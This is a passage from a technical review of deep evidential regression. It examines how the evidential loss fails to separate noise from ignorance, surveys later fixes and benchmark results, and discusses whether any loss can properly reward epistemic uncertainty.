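$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{NLL}} + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The penalty pushes $\nu$ and $\alpha$ down in proportion to the error. A network can therefore assign a lot of evidence to a prediction with little penalty only if the prediction is close to the target. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

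If the parcel arrives after 56 hours, the error is 6 and the NLL is 3.88. The error times the evidence is $6 \times 7.5 = 45$, so the penalty adds 0.45 to the loss with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 4.5 with $\lambda = 0.1$. In minutes, the error is 360 and the penalty is sixty times as large, but the NLL of the equivalent prediction rises only by the constant $\log 60 \approx 4.1$. A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one problem is therefore little guide to another unless the targets have a common scale. In their benchmark tests, Amini and colleagues rescaled all targets to a standard deviation of 1.

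"Deep Evidential Regression" tests several values of $\lambda$ on a simple curve, $y = x^3$ plus noise. As $\lambda$ decreased, the epistemic uncertainty outside the range of the training data fell towards zero, which made the network overconfident there. Larger values inflated it. The aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. The paper uses $\lambda = 0.01$ for this curve and 0.1 for estimating depth from photographs, and it lists the need to tune $\lambda$ as one of the method's main limitations. The manuscript-dating study uses the same loss with $\lambda = 0.1$.

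The penalty also lowers the evidence where the data are merely noisy, because Gaussian noise leaves an average absolute residual of about $0.8\sigma$ even when the predicted mean is perfect. After a reviewer raised this concern, Amini and colleagues tested a version of the cubic curve with more noise in the middle and reported that the network separated the two kinds of uncertainty. But for this test they replaced the absolute error in the penalty with a standardized one, so the result is weak evidence about the original loss.

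Like the Gaussian NLL, the evidential loss can weaken the gradient on the mean where the fit is poor. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential methods, describes this objection, which Oh and Shin raised in 2022. The evidential NLL multiplies the squared residual by $\nu$, so the network may reduce its loss by lowering $\nu$ rather than by improving the prediction. For the parcel with an error of 6, the NLL's gradient with respect to $\gamma$ has size 0.48. If $\nu$ falls to a tenth of its value while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gradient shrinks to 0.18. To fix this, Oh and Shin add a third loss term that depends only on the prediction error and is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

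### Why the penalty is not a divergence

Evidential classifiers often use a different penalty, based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty pulls the network's output towards a uniform distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, which represents no evidence. The counterpart in regression would be an NIG with $\nu = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$. But the divergence from this NIG is undefined, because its formula contains $\Gamma(0)$, which is infinite. Swapping the two distributions leads to a division by zero instead.

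Amini and colleagues' second objection was that a penalty should remove only misleading evidence. In classification, the list of wrong classes is short, so a penalty can reduce the evidence for those without reducing the evidence for the right one. This method doesn't carry over to regression, because a regression target has infinitely many wrong values.

"Deep Evidential Regression" also reports a test with a reference distribution that has a tiny amount of evidence, $\nu = \epsilon$ and $\alpha = 1 + \epsilon$. The results depended so strongly on $\epsilon$ that no value of $\lambda$ had the desired effect. This test is hard to interpret because the divergence formula in the paper's supplement lacks the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\nu/\epsilon)$, which makes the divergence grow without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks and would also push $\nu$ down. Without that term, the divergence gets smaller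 as $\nu$ rises, so it would reward extra evidence about the mean. If the code had the same omission, the failure would be expected.

A divergence is usable when the reference has a moderate amount of evidence. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) sets the reference's $\alpha$ to 1, chooses its $\beta$ for the task, and multiplies the divergence by the absolute error. But it sets the reference's $\nu$ to the network's output, so the terms in $\nu$ cancel and the penalty does not restrain $\nu$.

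### Counted evidence and predicted evidence

The language of imagined observations comes from Bayesian statistics, where real observations determine the counts. Start with an NIG with parameters $\gamma_0, \nu_0, \alpha_0, \beta_0$ and observe $n$ targets with average $\bar{y}$ and sum of squared deviations $S$. Bayes' rule then gives another NIG, with

$$\nu = \nu_0 + n, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\nu_0\gamma_0 + n\bar{y}}{\nu_0+n}, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_0 + \frac{n}{2}, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + \frac{S}{2} + \frac{\nu_0 n(\bar{y}-\gamma_0)^2}{2(\nu_0+n)}.$$

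Suppose a courier's customer starts with $\gamma_0 = 48$, $\nu_0 = 1$, $\alpha_0 = 2$ and $\beta_0 = 9$, so that the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 9. Nine deliveries then take 50 hours on average, with $S = 72$. The update gives $\nu = 10$, $\gamma = 49.8$, $\alpha = 6.5$ and $\beta = 46.8$. The aleatoric variance is now 8.5 and the epistemic variance 0.85. After 900 deliveries instead of nine, with the same average and $S = 8{,}100$, the aleatoric variance would be 9.0 and the epistemic variance 0.01. The epistemic variance shrinks because it equals the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, which increases by one with each delivery.

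DER does not count observations. The network outputs $\nu$ and $\alpha$ directly, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss averaged over the training examples. Because the loss is an average, a dataset ten times larger does not in itself make the counts they represent ten times larger. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) repeated the cubic test with 1,000 training examples and found that $\alpha$ settled near 2 throughout the training range. Taken literally, an $\alpha$ of 2 represents the information from four measurements of the variance.

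The outputs might still be useful as a score that tends to be high where the model is reliable. Wang (2026) takes this view in *ELECTRIC*, which is about reconstructing CT scans, and says that the NIG outputs have to be tested to establish whether they are useful. Wang also outlines a version closer to the Bayesian update, in which the network predicts the size, average and scatter of an imagined dataset, and the formulas above turn these into NIG parameters. Some dataset could always have produced the resulting parameters, at least if fractional counts are allowed. However, the network still guesses the size of the dataset, and Wang's experiments use the ordinary four outputs.

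*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) ties the counts more closely to the data. A network reduces each input to a short list of features, and a second model estimates the density of the training examples in the space of those features. The count at an input is this density times a fixed budget. Since a probability density must integrate to 1, raising it near the training data lowers it elsewhere. Where the density is close to zero, the prediction falls back to a preset prior with a large variance and the weight of a single observation.

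In *HERE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same update for a robot that maps its surroundings in three dimensions. The counts come from training here too, but they store the evidence in a grid, so new camera images change it only at nearby points.

### Several targets at once

A separate NIG for each target cannot represent correlations between targets, such as those between the errors in an object's two coordinates. Meinert and Lavin therefore replace the NIG with a *normal-inverse-Wishart* distribution, which covers a vector of means and a full covariance matrix. They also drop the penalty and instead fix the ratio between the two counts in advance. For $n$ targets, the network needs $n(n+3)/2 + 1$ outputs, or 6 for two targets and 66 for ten.

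They tested this by training 100 networks on 300 noisy points around a circle, with few points on one side. The evidence tended to be lower where the points were sparse, though not in every network. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, still describes research on this multivariate version as limited.

### Tests on a curve and nine datasets

Amini and colleagues first tested the method on the cubic curve $y = x^3$ with a noise standard deviation of 3. They trained networks with three hidden layers on inputs between −4 and 4 and examined the predictions between −6 and 6. With the penalty, the epistemic uncertainty was small in the training range and grew outside it, much like that of an ensemble of five networks. They showed this in plots but gave no numerical score. They also judged the aleatoric uncertainty accurate in the training range, but Meinert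 and colleagues later found it far too small there.

The second test covered nine standard regression datasets. For each one, Amini and colleagues trained on 20 random splits and compared the averages with published results for Monte Carlo dropout and for ensembles of five Gaussian networks. Lower values are better in every column.

| Dataset | Mean error: DER | Ensemble | Dropout | NLL: DER | Ensemble | Dropout |
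|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.06 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 5.85 | 6.03 | 5.23 | 3.01 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 2.06 | 2.09 | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −0.95 |
| Naval | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −5.73 | −5.63 | −3.80 |
| Power | 4.23 | 4.11 | 4.02 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| Protein | 4.64 | 4.71 | 4.36 | 2.63 | 2.83 | 2.89 |
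| Wine | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.55 |

DER had the lowest average NLL on seven datasets and was within 0.02 of the best on the other two. Its lead over ensembles was mostly small compared with the reported margins of error, with the protein data the only clear exception. Dropout predicted the mean more accurately on six datasets. DER took about a quarter to a third as long per prediction as the other two methods, even though those ran their five passes in parallel.

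These are good results for a single network, but the NLL depends only on the final $t$-distribution. Different splits of the total variance into noise and ignorance can produce the same distribution, and therefore the same NLL, so the scores cannot show that DER separates the two. The shape of the distribution may also explain part of the advantage, since networks with an ordinary Student's $t$ output did well on likelihood in Seitzer and colleagues' tests. Amini and colleagues did not compare DER with such a network.

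### Depth from indoor photographs

The largest test was to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. Amini and colleagues used more than 27,000 pairs of images and depth measurements from NYU Depth v2, a collection of indoor scenes, and used different scenes for training and testing. They trained each type of model three times. The DER network produced four numbers per pixel.

DER had the lowest calibration error, at 0.033, compared with 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. Removing the pixels with the highest uncertainty steadily reduced the average error of the rest. An ensemble of five had a similar mean error (0.023, against 0.024 for DER) but used five times as many weights and took more than three times as long per prediction.

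The comparison favors DER in one respect, because the dropout and ensemble networks in this test predicted only a depth for each pixel and learned no noise variance. Their uncertainty could come only from disagreement between predictions, which would make the intervals too narrow where the measurements are noisy. An ensemble of MVE networks would have been a fairer comparison. The ranking by average NLL is also different, with −1.23 for dropout with five passes, −1.13 for DER and −1.08 for an ensemble of five, although these differences are within the margins of error.

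In the supplement, Amini and colleagues describe the calibration curves as a test of the epistemic uncertainty. A correct epistemic variance excludes the noise, so intervals based on it alone should cover too few targets if the noise is substantial. If they built their intervals from the epistemic variance alone, the low calibration error suggests that DER's epistemic variance includes noise.

Charpentier and colleagues later ran DER themselves when they tested their own method. They measured calibration with the score of Kuleshov and colleagues, where lower is better:

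| Dataset | DER | Dropout | Ensemble | Natural Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 3.77 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 1.95 |
| Kin8nm | 3.74 | 3.13 | 2.69 | 2.04 |
| Concrete | 7.36 | 3.03 | 3.81 | 5.41 |
| Indoor depth | 1.05 | 4.03 | not tested | 1.14 |

DER again did well on indoor depth, where its mean error was 29 cm compared with 47 cm for dropout. It was also better calibrated than dropout and ensembles on the bicycle data. On Kin8nm and concrete it was worse calibrated than both methods, although it had the lowest NLL on these datasets in the original comparison. The difference may arise partly because the NLL also depends on accuracy and sharpness, and partly because the original study used published scores instead of fresh runs.

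## Why the evidential loss does not fix the split between noise and ignorance

DER reports how much of its total variance comes from noise and how much from ignorance, but the likelihood is the same however the network divides that total. The penalty on evidence does vary with the division, but it is always lowest for the one with the least noise, whatever the data. The division a trained network reports therefore depends largely on how its training happened to proceed.

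### Three numbers from four outputs

The argument has three premises.

1. The targets enter the likelihood only through the Student's $t$-distribution that the network predicts at each input.
2. Three numbers determine this distribution: its center, its scale and its degrees of freedom.
3. The network has four outputs.

Many different outputs therefore give the same $t$-distribution and fit any data equally well. The distribution determines $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, because its center is $\gamma$ and it has $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom. But $\nu$ and $\beta$ appear only in the squared scale, $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$, so a change in $\beta$ can cancel any change in $\nu$. Meinert and Lavin pointed this out in 2021. *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (Gao, Sick and Götz-Hahn, 2026) proves that any $t$-distribution with a finite variance is compatible with every positive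 ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance.

For example, if $\alpha = 2$ and the squared scale is 9, then $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$ must equal 18, so $\beta = 18\nu/(1+\nu)$. The table shows three pairs of $\nu$ and $\beta$ that satisfy this equation, with the loss for a residual of 3 and a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.01$.

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | NLL | Penalty |
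|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 2.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 16.36 | 2.64 | 0.07 |

The total variance is 18 in every row, and the NLL would also be equal across the rows for any other residual. But the rows lead to opposite conclusions about whether to collect more data. In the first row, more data could remove at most a tenth of the variance, while in the last row it could remove about nine tenths. A larger training set would not show which row is right, because it would only determine the $t$-distribution more precisely.

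### Which way the penalty pushes

The penalty is $\lambda|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$, so for any nonzero residual it falls as $\nu$ falls. Along the line in the example, the total loss keeps decreasing as $\nu$ approaches zero, while the aleatoric variance approaches zero and the epistemic variance approaches 18. A larger residual or a larger $\lambda$ makes the loss fall more steeply. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss is constant along the line.

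The data determine the center and scale of the $t$-distribution and, less precisely, its degrees of freedom. They do not determine the position along this line, which DER reports as the split between noise and ignorance. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the loss can be minimized independently of the data, but this is true only of that position.

Amini and colleagues designed the penalty to discourage misplaced evidence, not to choose a split between noise and ignorance. The penalty does break the tie between possible splits, but a network that fully minimized it would attribute all of the noise to ignorance.

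### Fifty networks on a cubic curve

Real networks stop before that point. To find out where and why, Meinert and colleagues repeated the original test on the curve $y = x^3$ with 50 networks, each starting from different random weights, and kept the original $\lambda$ of 0.01.

As in the original paper, the epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training range. The true noise had a standard deviation of 3 at every input, but the estimated aleatoric uncertainty varied with the input and peaked at only about 0.7.

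The networks had nevertheless learned roughly how large the errors would be, since the scale of the $t$-distribution was close to 3, but they assigned nearly all of the variance to ignorance. Because $\alpha$ settled near 2, the worked example applies almost exactly. An aleatoric variance of $0.7^2 = 0.49$ out of a total of 18 implies that $\nu$ was about 0.03 and that 97% of the variance counted as epistemic, even at the peak.

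Meinert and colleagues trace the low values of $\nu$ to the start of training. The penalty pulls $\nu$ down in proportion to the residual, so the pull is strongest early on and weakens as the network fits the curve. The residuals in the first few passes through the data therefore largely determine the final $\nu$. Inputs that the network fits slowly get a lower $\nu$ than those it fits quickly, so DER's epistemic uncertainty measures how fast the network converged at each input.

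Convergence speed has some connection to ignorance, since networks often take longer to fit regions with little data. But it also depends on the shape of the curve. The cubic reaches 64 at $x = 4$, so a network whose first predictions are near zero starts with far larger errors at the ends of the range than in the middle. If the low $\nu$ at the ends carries over to inputs just beyond them, this alone could produce much of the rise in uncertainty outside the training range.

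The NLL keeps $\nu$ from falling straight to zero. *Improving Evidential Deep Learning via Multi-task Learning* (Oh and Shin, 2022) shows that the NLL lowers $\nu$ when the squared residual exceeds the squared scale and raises it when the squared residual is smaller. Early in training the residuals are large, so the NLL and the penalty both lower $\nu$, and the predicted distribution becomes too wide. As the residuals shrink, the NLL starts to narrow the distribution, against the penalty. Training moves along the line towards lower $\nu$ only once the scale is about right, and by then the residuals are small and the movement is slow. The reported split therefore also depends, in principle, on when training stops.

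Meinert and colleagues also tried attaching a penalty on $\nu$ to likelihoods that do not contain $\nu$. The usual training algorithms then drove $\nu$ to zero almost immediately, even with a very small $\lambda$.

### Redefined measures

Meinert and colleagues propose reading the outputs differently:

$$u'_{\mathrm{al}} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}}, \qquad u'_{\mathrm{ep}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}}.$$

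The new aleatoric measure is the scale of the $t$-distribution, and the new epistemic measure is the ratio of the two old standard deviations. In the worked example, the aleatoric measure is 3 in all three rows, while the epistemic measure is 0.33, 1 and 3.16. The data therefore determine the aleatoric measure, but the epistemic measure is just the position along the line. The new definitions confine the ambiguity to the epistemic measure but do not resolve it.

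On the cubic curve, the new aleatoric measure is close to the true value of 3. A small offset remains because the scale of a $t$-distribution with few degrees of freedom differs slightly from the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise it is fitted to. Like the variance of an MVE network, this measure includes the error of a badly fitted mean. The epistemic measure has no units, so a user can't add it to the noise to get an interval.

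They also divided the residual in the penalty by the predicted scale so that noise alone lowers $\nu$ less. This made no significant difference on the cubic curve, where the noise is constant.

A simpler version replaces the $t$-distribution with a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2 = \beta/\nu$ and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}' = \log\sigma^2 + (1+\lambda\nu)\,\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For any given $\sigma^2$, this loss also falls as $\nu$ approaches zero, so the data still do not determine $\nu$. Fifty networks trained with it gave similar average results on the cubic curve but varied much more from run to run. Meinert and colleagues infer that DER works partly because its redundant parameters slow the fall of $\nu$ and make the result less dependent on the starting weights.

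### A narrow pulse and changing noise

Meinert and colleagues tested how noise affects the epistemic estimate by training on a narrow pulse. The target is 1 within 0.0025 of $x = 0.5$ and 0 everywhere else. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the center and 0.1 to the right. A small network can't fit such a narrow pulse, so the epistemic uncertainty should be high there and equal on both sides.

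With the original loss, the epistemic estimate was lopsided because it included some of the noise on the right. With the Gaussian version, it was roughly symmetric and the noise estimate was better too, although results still varied between runs. The standardized penalty thus removes one distortion from the ranking of inputs, but it doesn't give the epistemic values a meaningful scale.

### Indoor depth again

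Meinert and colleagues returned to the indoor photographs, using the original code and changing only the formula for the uncertainty. The original epistemic standard deviation was nearly equal to the scale of the whole $t$-distribution, as expected if $\nu$ is small. The epistemic variance that was well calibrated in the original test therefore already included the noise.

Removing the most uncertain pixels worked about equally well with either quantity, and less well with the new epistemic measure, $1/\sqrt{\nu}$. So DER's success on this task came from the total width, which the likelihood determines, not from the split between noise and ignorance.

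An ordinary MVE network also has a total width, so Meinert and colleagues trained one on the same task and used its standard deviation as if it were epistemic uncertainty. After 26,000 training steps, the network was well calibrated. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but better at distinguishing indoor scenes from images in an unrelated driving dataset. They suspect that a similar shift explains DER's good results. In their simulations, the predicted width was much larger than the noise wherever the fit was poor, so when the real noise is small, a large width mostly indicates a poor fit. They present this explanation as speculation because the depth data are too complex to check it directly.

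### The case for DER as a heuristic

Despite these findings, Meinert and colleagues do not advise against using DER. They argue that its numerical values matter less if the system uses high uncertainty only to reject a prediction and hand the decision to a person. The system then needs only a score that tends to be higher where the model is unreliable. DER provides one in a single pass, without training on out-of-distribution examples.

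This defence is reasonable but narrow. It doesn't cover decisions that depend on the size of the epistemic variance, such as whether more data would be worth its cost. It also leaves open whether DER is better for rejection than a plain MVE network, which is simpler to train. Meinert and colleagues recommend checking the scores carefully in each application. They say they could not fix the underlying problem, and they suspect that no method based purely on a loss can separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly.

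### Repairs for vanishing gradients

Several later papers modify the evidential loss because some of its gradients vanish during training. Oh and Shin are concerned that the gradient on the mean can shrink as $\nu$ falls. This happens when the predicted distribution widens, not when the outputs move along the flat line. In all three rows of the worked example, a residual of 3 gives a gradient of 0.33 on the mean.

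The error term that Oh and Shin add becomes linear above a threshold so that it does not work against the NLL when the NLL is widening the distribution. The threshold depends only on $\alpha$ and $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so the added term has the same value everywhere along the flat direction. The term improved accuracy on tasks such as predicting how strongly a drug binds to its target, but it does not remove the flat direction or move the parameters along it.

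Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, look at $\alpha$ instead. The network computes it as $\alpha = 1 + \log(1+e^{o})$ from an unrestricted output $o$, and the slope of this function vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 1.01$, only about 1% of the gradient on $\alpha$ reaches $o$, so the network can get stuck at very high uncertainty. They add the term

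$$-\lambda_1|y-\gamma|\log\big(e^{\alpha-1}-1\big).$$

The logarithm equals $o$, so the gradient with respect to $o$ is $-\lambda_1|y-\gamma|$ however close $\alpha$ is to 1. The term doesn't contain $\nu$ or $\beta$, so it too is constant along the flat line.

The new term also raises $\alpha$ when the error is large, whereas the original penalty lowers it. If $\lambda_1$ is larger than $\lambda$, the combined loss has no lower bound, because $\alpha$ can grow indefinitely while $\beta$ grows with it to keep the scale constant. In tests on the cubic curve, the repaired network's uncertainty matched its errors well, including when training started with $\alpha$ close to 1. But Ye and colleagues created that starting point deliberately, so the test shows that the term can free a stuck network but doesn't measure how often networks get stuck.

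Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, also blame the functions that keep the outputs positive, and they add a term whose gradient does not fade. If such a term raises $\nu$, it pushes the outputs along the flat line in the opposite direction to the penalty. The relative strengths of the two terms determine where they balance, and the data cannot show whether that point is right.

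*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) gives the most general treatment of vanishing gradients, but it concerns classification. In one small test, an evidential classifier learned only two of four training images because its gradients for the other two vanished. The paper's remedy increases the evidence for the correct class. DER has no classes and has different outputs, so this remedy does not remove DER's flat direction.

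### Tying the counts together

A more direct repair gives the network only three free outputs. Meinert and Lavin do this by fixing the ratio between the two counts of imagined observations. For a single target, this means $2\alpha = r\nu$, where $r$ is constant. Each $t$-distribution then corresponds to exactly one split between noise and ignorance, which removes the flat direction in the loss.

The choice of $r$ now determines the split. With $\alpha = 2$ and a total variance of 18, the epistemic variance is 3.6 when $r = 1$ (which gives $\nu = 4$), 9 when $r = 4$, and 16.36 when $r = 40$. The likelihood is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to choose $r$. Meinert and Lavin accept this limitation and say that users who need the overall scale of the two uncertainties must rescale them.

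Even the relative values have a questionable basis, because they now depend entirely on $\alpha$, which describes how heavy the tails are. Suppose the noise itself follows a $t$-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the network has learned it perfectly from unlimited data. With $r = 1$, its outputs would still count a fifth of the variance as ignorance. The heaviness of the tails is also hard to estimate. In simulations with 200 fits per sample size, Meinert and Lavin found that small samples gave biased estimates of the degrees of freedom.

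*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2026) compares this constraint, $2\alpha = \nu$, with the original penalty. Its networks predict scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how often particles collide in a given way. The paper notes that three parameters cannot determine four outputs, and presents the penalty and the constraint as two ways to deal with this.

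On noise-free data, the two versions were equally accurate, with average relative errors of about 0.003%, and both reported much less epistemic than aleatoric uncertainty. The constraint partly explains this for the constrained version. Because $\alpha$ is always above 1, $\nu$ is above 2, so the epistemic variance is always less than half the aleatoric variance.

With the penalty at the same $\lambda$ of 0.01, the network attributed nearly all the variance to ignorance on the cubic curve but very little on the amplitudes. This is probably because the penalty is proportional to the error, and the errors on the amplitudes were too small for it to change $\nu$ much. If so, the size of the errors determined the split in both cases.

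Bahl and colleagues also added noise to the amplitudes in a narrow band of energies. The penalty gave significantly worse results than the constraint, which recovered noise levels of 1% and 10% well but blurred the edges of the band at 0.1%. This favors the constraint as a way to train a stable network, but it is not evidence that the network can separate noise from ignorance, because the test measured only how well the network recovered the noise.

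### Letting a prior choose

A full prior distribution can also select one point on the line. Wang (2026), in *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder*, studies an NIG distribution inside a network that compresses and reconstructs data, where the same ambiguity arises. Adding the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed NIG prior makes the loss strictly larger at every point on the line except one. Wang derives this point exactly. With prior parameters $\gamma_0, \nu_0, \alpha_0, \beta_0$ and $c = \beta(1+1/\nu)$, it is

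$$\nu = B - \alpha_0 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\big(B-\alpha_0-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + 2B}, \qquad B = \frac{\nu_0}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{c}\Big[\beta_0 + \frac{\nu_0}{2}(\gamma-\gamma_0)^2\Big].$$

This removes the flat direction from the loss, but the prior then determines the split. The courier's customer from the previous section started with $\gamma_0 = 48$, $\nu_0 = 1$, $\alpha_0 = 2$ and $\beta_0 = 9$. If the network predicts the $t$-distribution from the worked example with a center of 48, the formula gives $\nu = 1$ and aleatoric and epistemic variances of 9 each. Changing the prior to $\nu_0 = 9$ and $\beta_0 = 16.2$ leaves the customer's beliefs about the next delivery time the same, but the formula then gives $\nu = 9$, an aleatoric variance of 16.2 and an epistemic variance of 1.8.

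The selected point also depends oddly on the prediction. With the first prior and a prediction of 54 hours instead of 48, $\nu$ rises to 3.8 and the epistemic variance falls from 9 to 3.7. The network appears less ignorant because its prediction is further from the prior's center. A larger noise variance makes that distance less surprising, so the divergence shifts variance from ignorance to noise. Wang states that the selected split contains no information beyond the $t$-distribution and the prior.

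### Information from outside the likelihood

Pairs of readings that share the same unknown mean and variance would separate noise from ignorance. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the mean, so the variance of the difference is twice the aleatoric variance. The three rows of the worked example predict 32.4, 18 and 3.3 for this variance, and repeated pairs would soon distinguish them. DER never makes this comparison, because its loss scores every target separately.

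Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, applies a related idea to CT scans, where a simulator can produce the same scan many times with fresh noise. A network first learns the three numbers of the $t$-distribution from the likelihood alone, and its weights then stay fixed. The noisy scans of each training object pass through this network 32 times, and the variance of the resulting images serves as the aleatoric variance $V_a$. An extra output learns to predict it from a single scan. With $V$ for the total variance, the missing parameters follow by algebra:

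$$\beta = (\alpha-1)V_a, \qquad \nu = \frac{V_a}{V - V_a}.$$

In the worked example, a measured noise variance of 9 would give $\beta = 9$ and $\nu = 1$. On 30 new simulated objects, the rank correlation between predicted and measured noise variance ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the radiation dose. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.6 at the best dose and 2.6 at the worst.

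This method uses real information to remove the flat direction, at least where someone can repeat the measurement. But it computes the epistemic variance by subtraction, so any error in the other two numbers affects the result, and Wang had no true value to compare it with. The method also measures how much the reconstruction changes with the noise, which isn't quite the same as how uncertain the true image is. For example, a network that ignored its input would have an aleatoric variance of zero, however uncertain the true image was.

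Gao and colleagues get their extra information by hiding parts of a time series. During training, their method, MORSE, predicts the same hidden points from four different sets of visible points. It measures how much the four predictions vary, divides this by the noise variance, and trains $1/\nu$ to match the ratio. The part of the loss that fits the data doesn't contain $\nu$, so $\nu$ has its own target.

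They compared MORSE with DER and with both of Meinert and colleagues' modified losses on simulated curves. One reference was the variance of predictions across 20 networks trained on separate datasets, which is close to the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty. The other was how much an ideal prediction varies with the visible points. Converted from average errors in the log variance, the typical factors by which each method missed were:

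| Method | Variation across training sets | Variation across visible points |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 31 | 8.6 |
| DER with standardized residuals | 41 | 11 |
| Gaussian version | 279 | 76 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Ensemble of five on resampled data | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| MORSE | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Neither modified loss improved on the original. For the three evidential methods, the median estimate was 8 to 79 times the second reference. These estimates are too high, which is the direction the penalty pushes them. Their rank correlations with this reference were 0.51 to 0.53, nearly the same as MORSE's 0.54. This fits Meinert and colleagues' view that only relative values are informative, although correlations of this size still leave many inputs in the wrong order.

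MORSE's scale is better, but its $\nu$ describes how much a prediction depends on which part of the series is visible, and this dependence can remain even with unlimited training data. Both ensembles estimated variation across training sets more accurately than MORSE. On a second benchmark, a longer version of the pulse test, ensembles of five were closer than MORSE to both references.

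## Whether any loss can reward honest epistemic uncertainty

Two forecasters predict the toss of a coin. One is certain that the coin is fair. The other knows nothing about its bias and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2, so no score based on a single toss can distinguish them. A score based on two tosses of the same coin can, because the first forecaster gives two heads a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/3, the average of $p^2$ for $p$ between 0 and 1. The second forecaster's probability is higher because a first head suggests that the coin favours heads.

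Most training data have one target for each input, like a single toss. The flat direction in DER's likelihood is therefore one case of a more general problem that a better loss on the same data would not remove.

### Honest reports and single targets

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss can be strictly proper for second-order distributions, as the NLL is for ordinary ones. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters, such as the coin's bias or a Gaussian's mean and variance. A forecaster believes in a distribution $Q$ over $\theta$, reports a distribution $R$, and pays $L(R, y)$ once the target $y$ is known. Her expected penalty is

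$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid\theta)}\big[L(R,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \bar p_Q}\big[L(R,y)\big], \qquad \bar p_Q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[p(y\mid\theta)\big].$$

The right-hand side depends on her belief only through the averaged prediction $\bar p_Q$. The two coin forecasters have the same averaged prediction, so they expect the same loss for every report, and the same reports are best for both. A strictly proper loss would make each forecaster's own belief her only best report, which is impossible here because their beliefs differ. The argument applies to both classification and regression, and adding a penalty term to $L$ doesn't help as long as the loss scores one target at a time.

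Some losses are still proper in the weaker sense that no report scores better than the honest one. For example, squared error on the averaged prediction neither punishes nor rewards honesty about ignorance. The theorems of Bengs and colleagues rule out even weakly proper losses under certain conditions, but one set of conditions is too broad, because squared error on the averaged prediction satisfies it and is weakly proper.

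They also prove that DER's full loss fails the weaker test. Suppose a forecaster knows for certain that the target is Gaussian, and knows its mean and its standard deviation of 3. To report this certainty in DER, she would need enormous values of $\nu$ and $\alpha$. But the penalty multiplies the evidence by the absolute error, which averages 2.4 even with a perfect mean. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a $\nu$ of 10,000 alone adds about 480 to her expected loss, so she can lower that loss by reporting less certainty than she has.

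### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

There are two common ways to turn an ordinary loss $L_1$ into one for second-order distributions. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, call them the inner and the outer loss:

$$L_{\text{inner}} = L_1\big(y,\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[p(y\mid\theta)]\big), \qquad L_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L_1(y,\; p(y\mid\theta))\big].$$

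The *inner loss* averages the candidate predictions and then scores the result. DER uses this loss and adds its own penalty. The *outer loss* scores each candidate prediction separately and then averages the scores. It is more common in classification, but the Natural Posterior Network also uses it for regression.

With the NLL as $L_1$, the inner loss for one toss is 0.69 nats for both coin forecasters. The outer loss is also 0.69 for the one who is certain that the coin is fair, but it is 1 for the one who admits to knowing nothing, because $-\log p$ averages 1 over $[0, 1]$. So the outer loss penalises the spread of the second-order distribution, while the inner loss does not depend on it.

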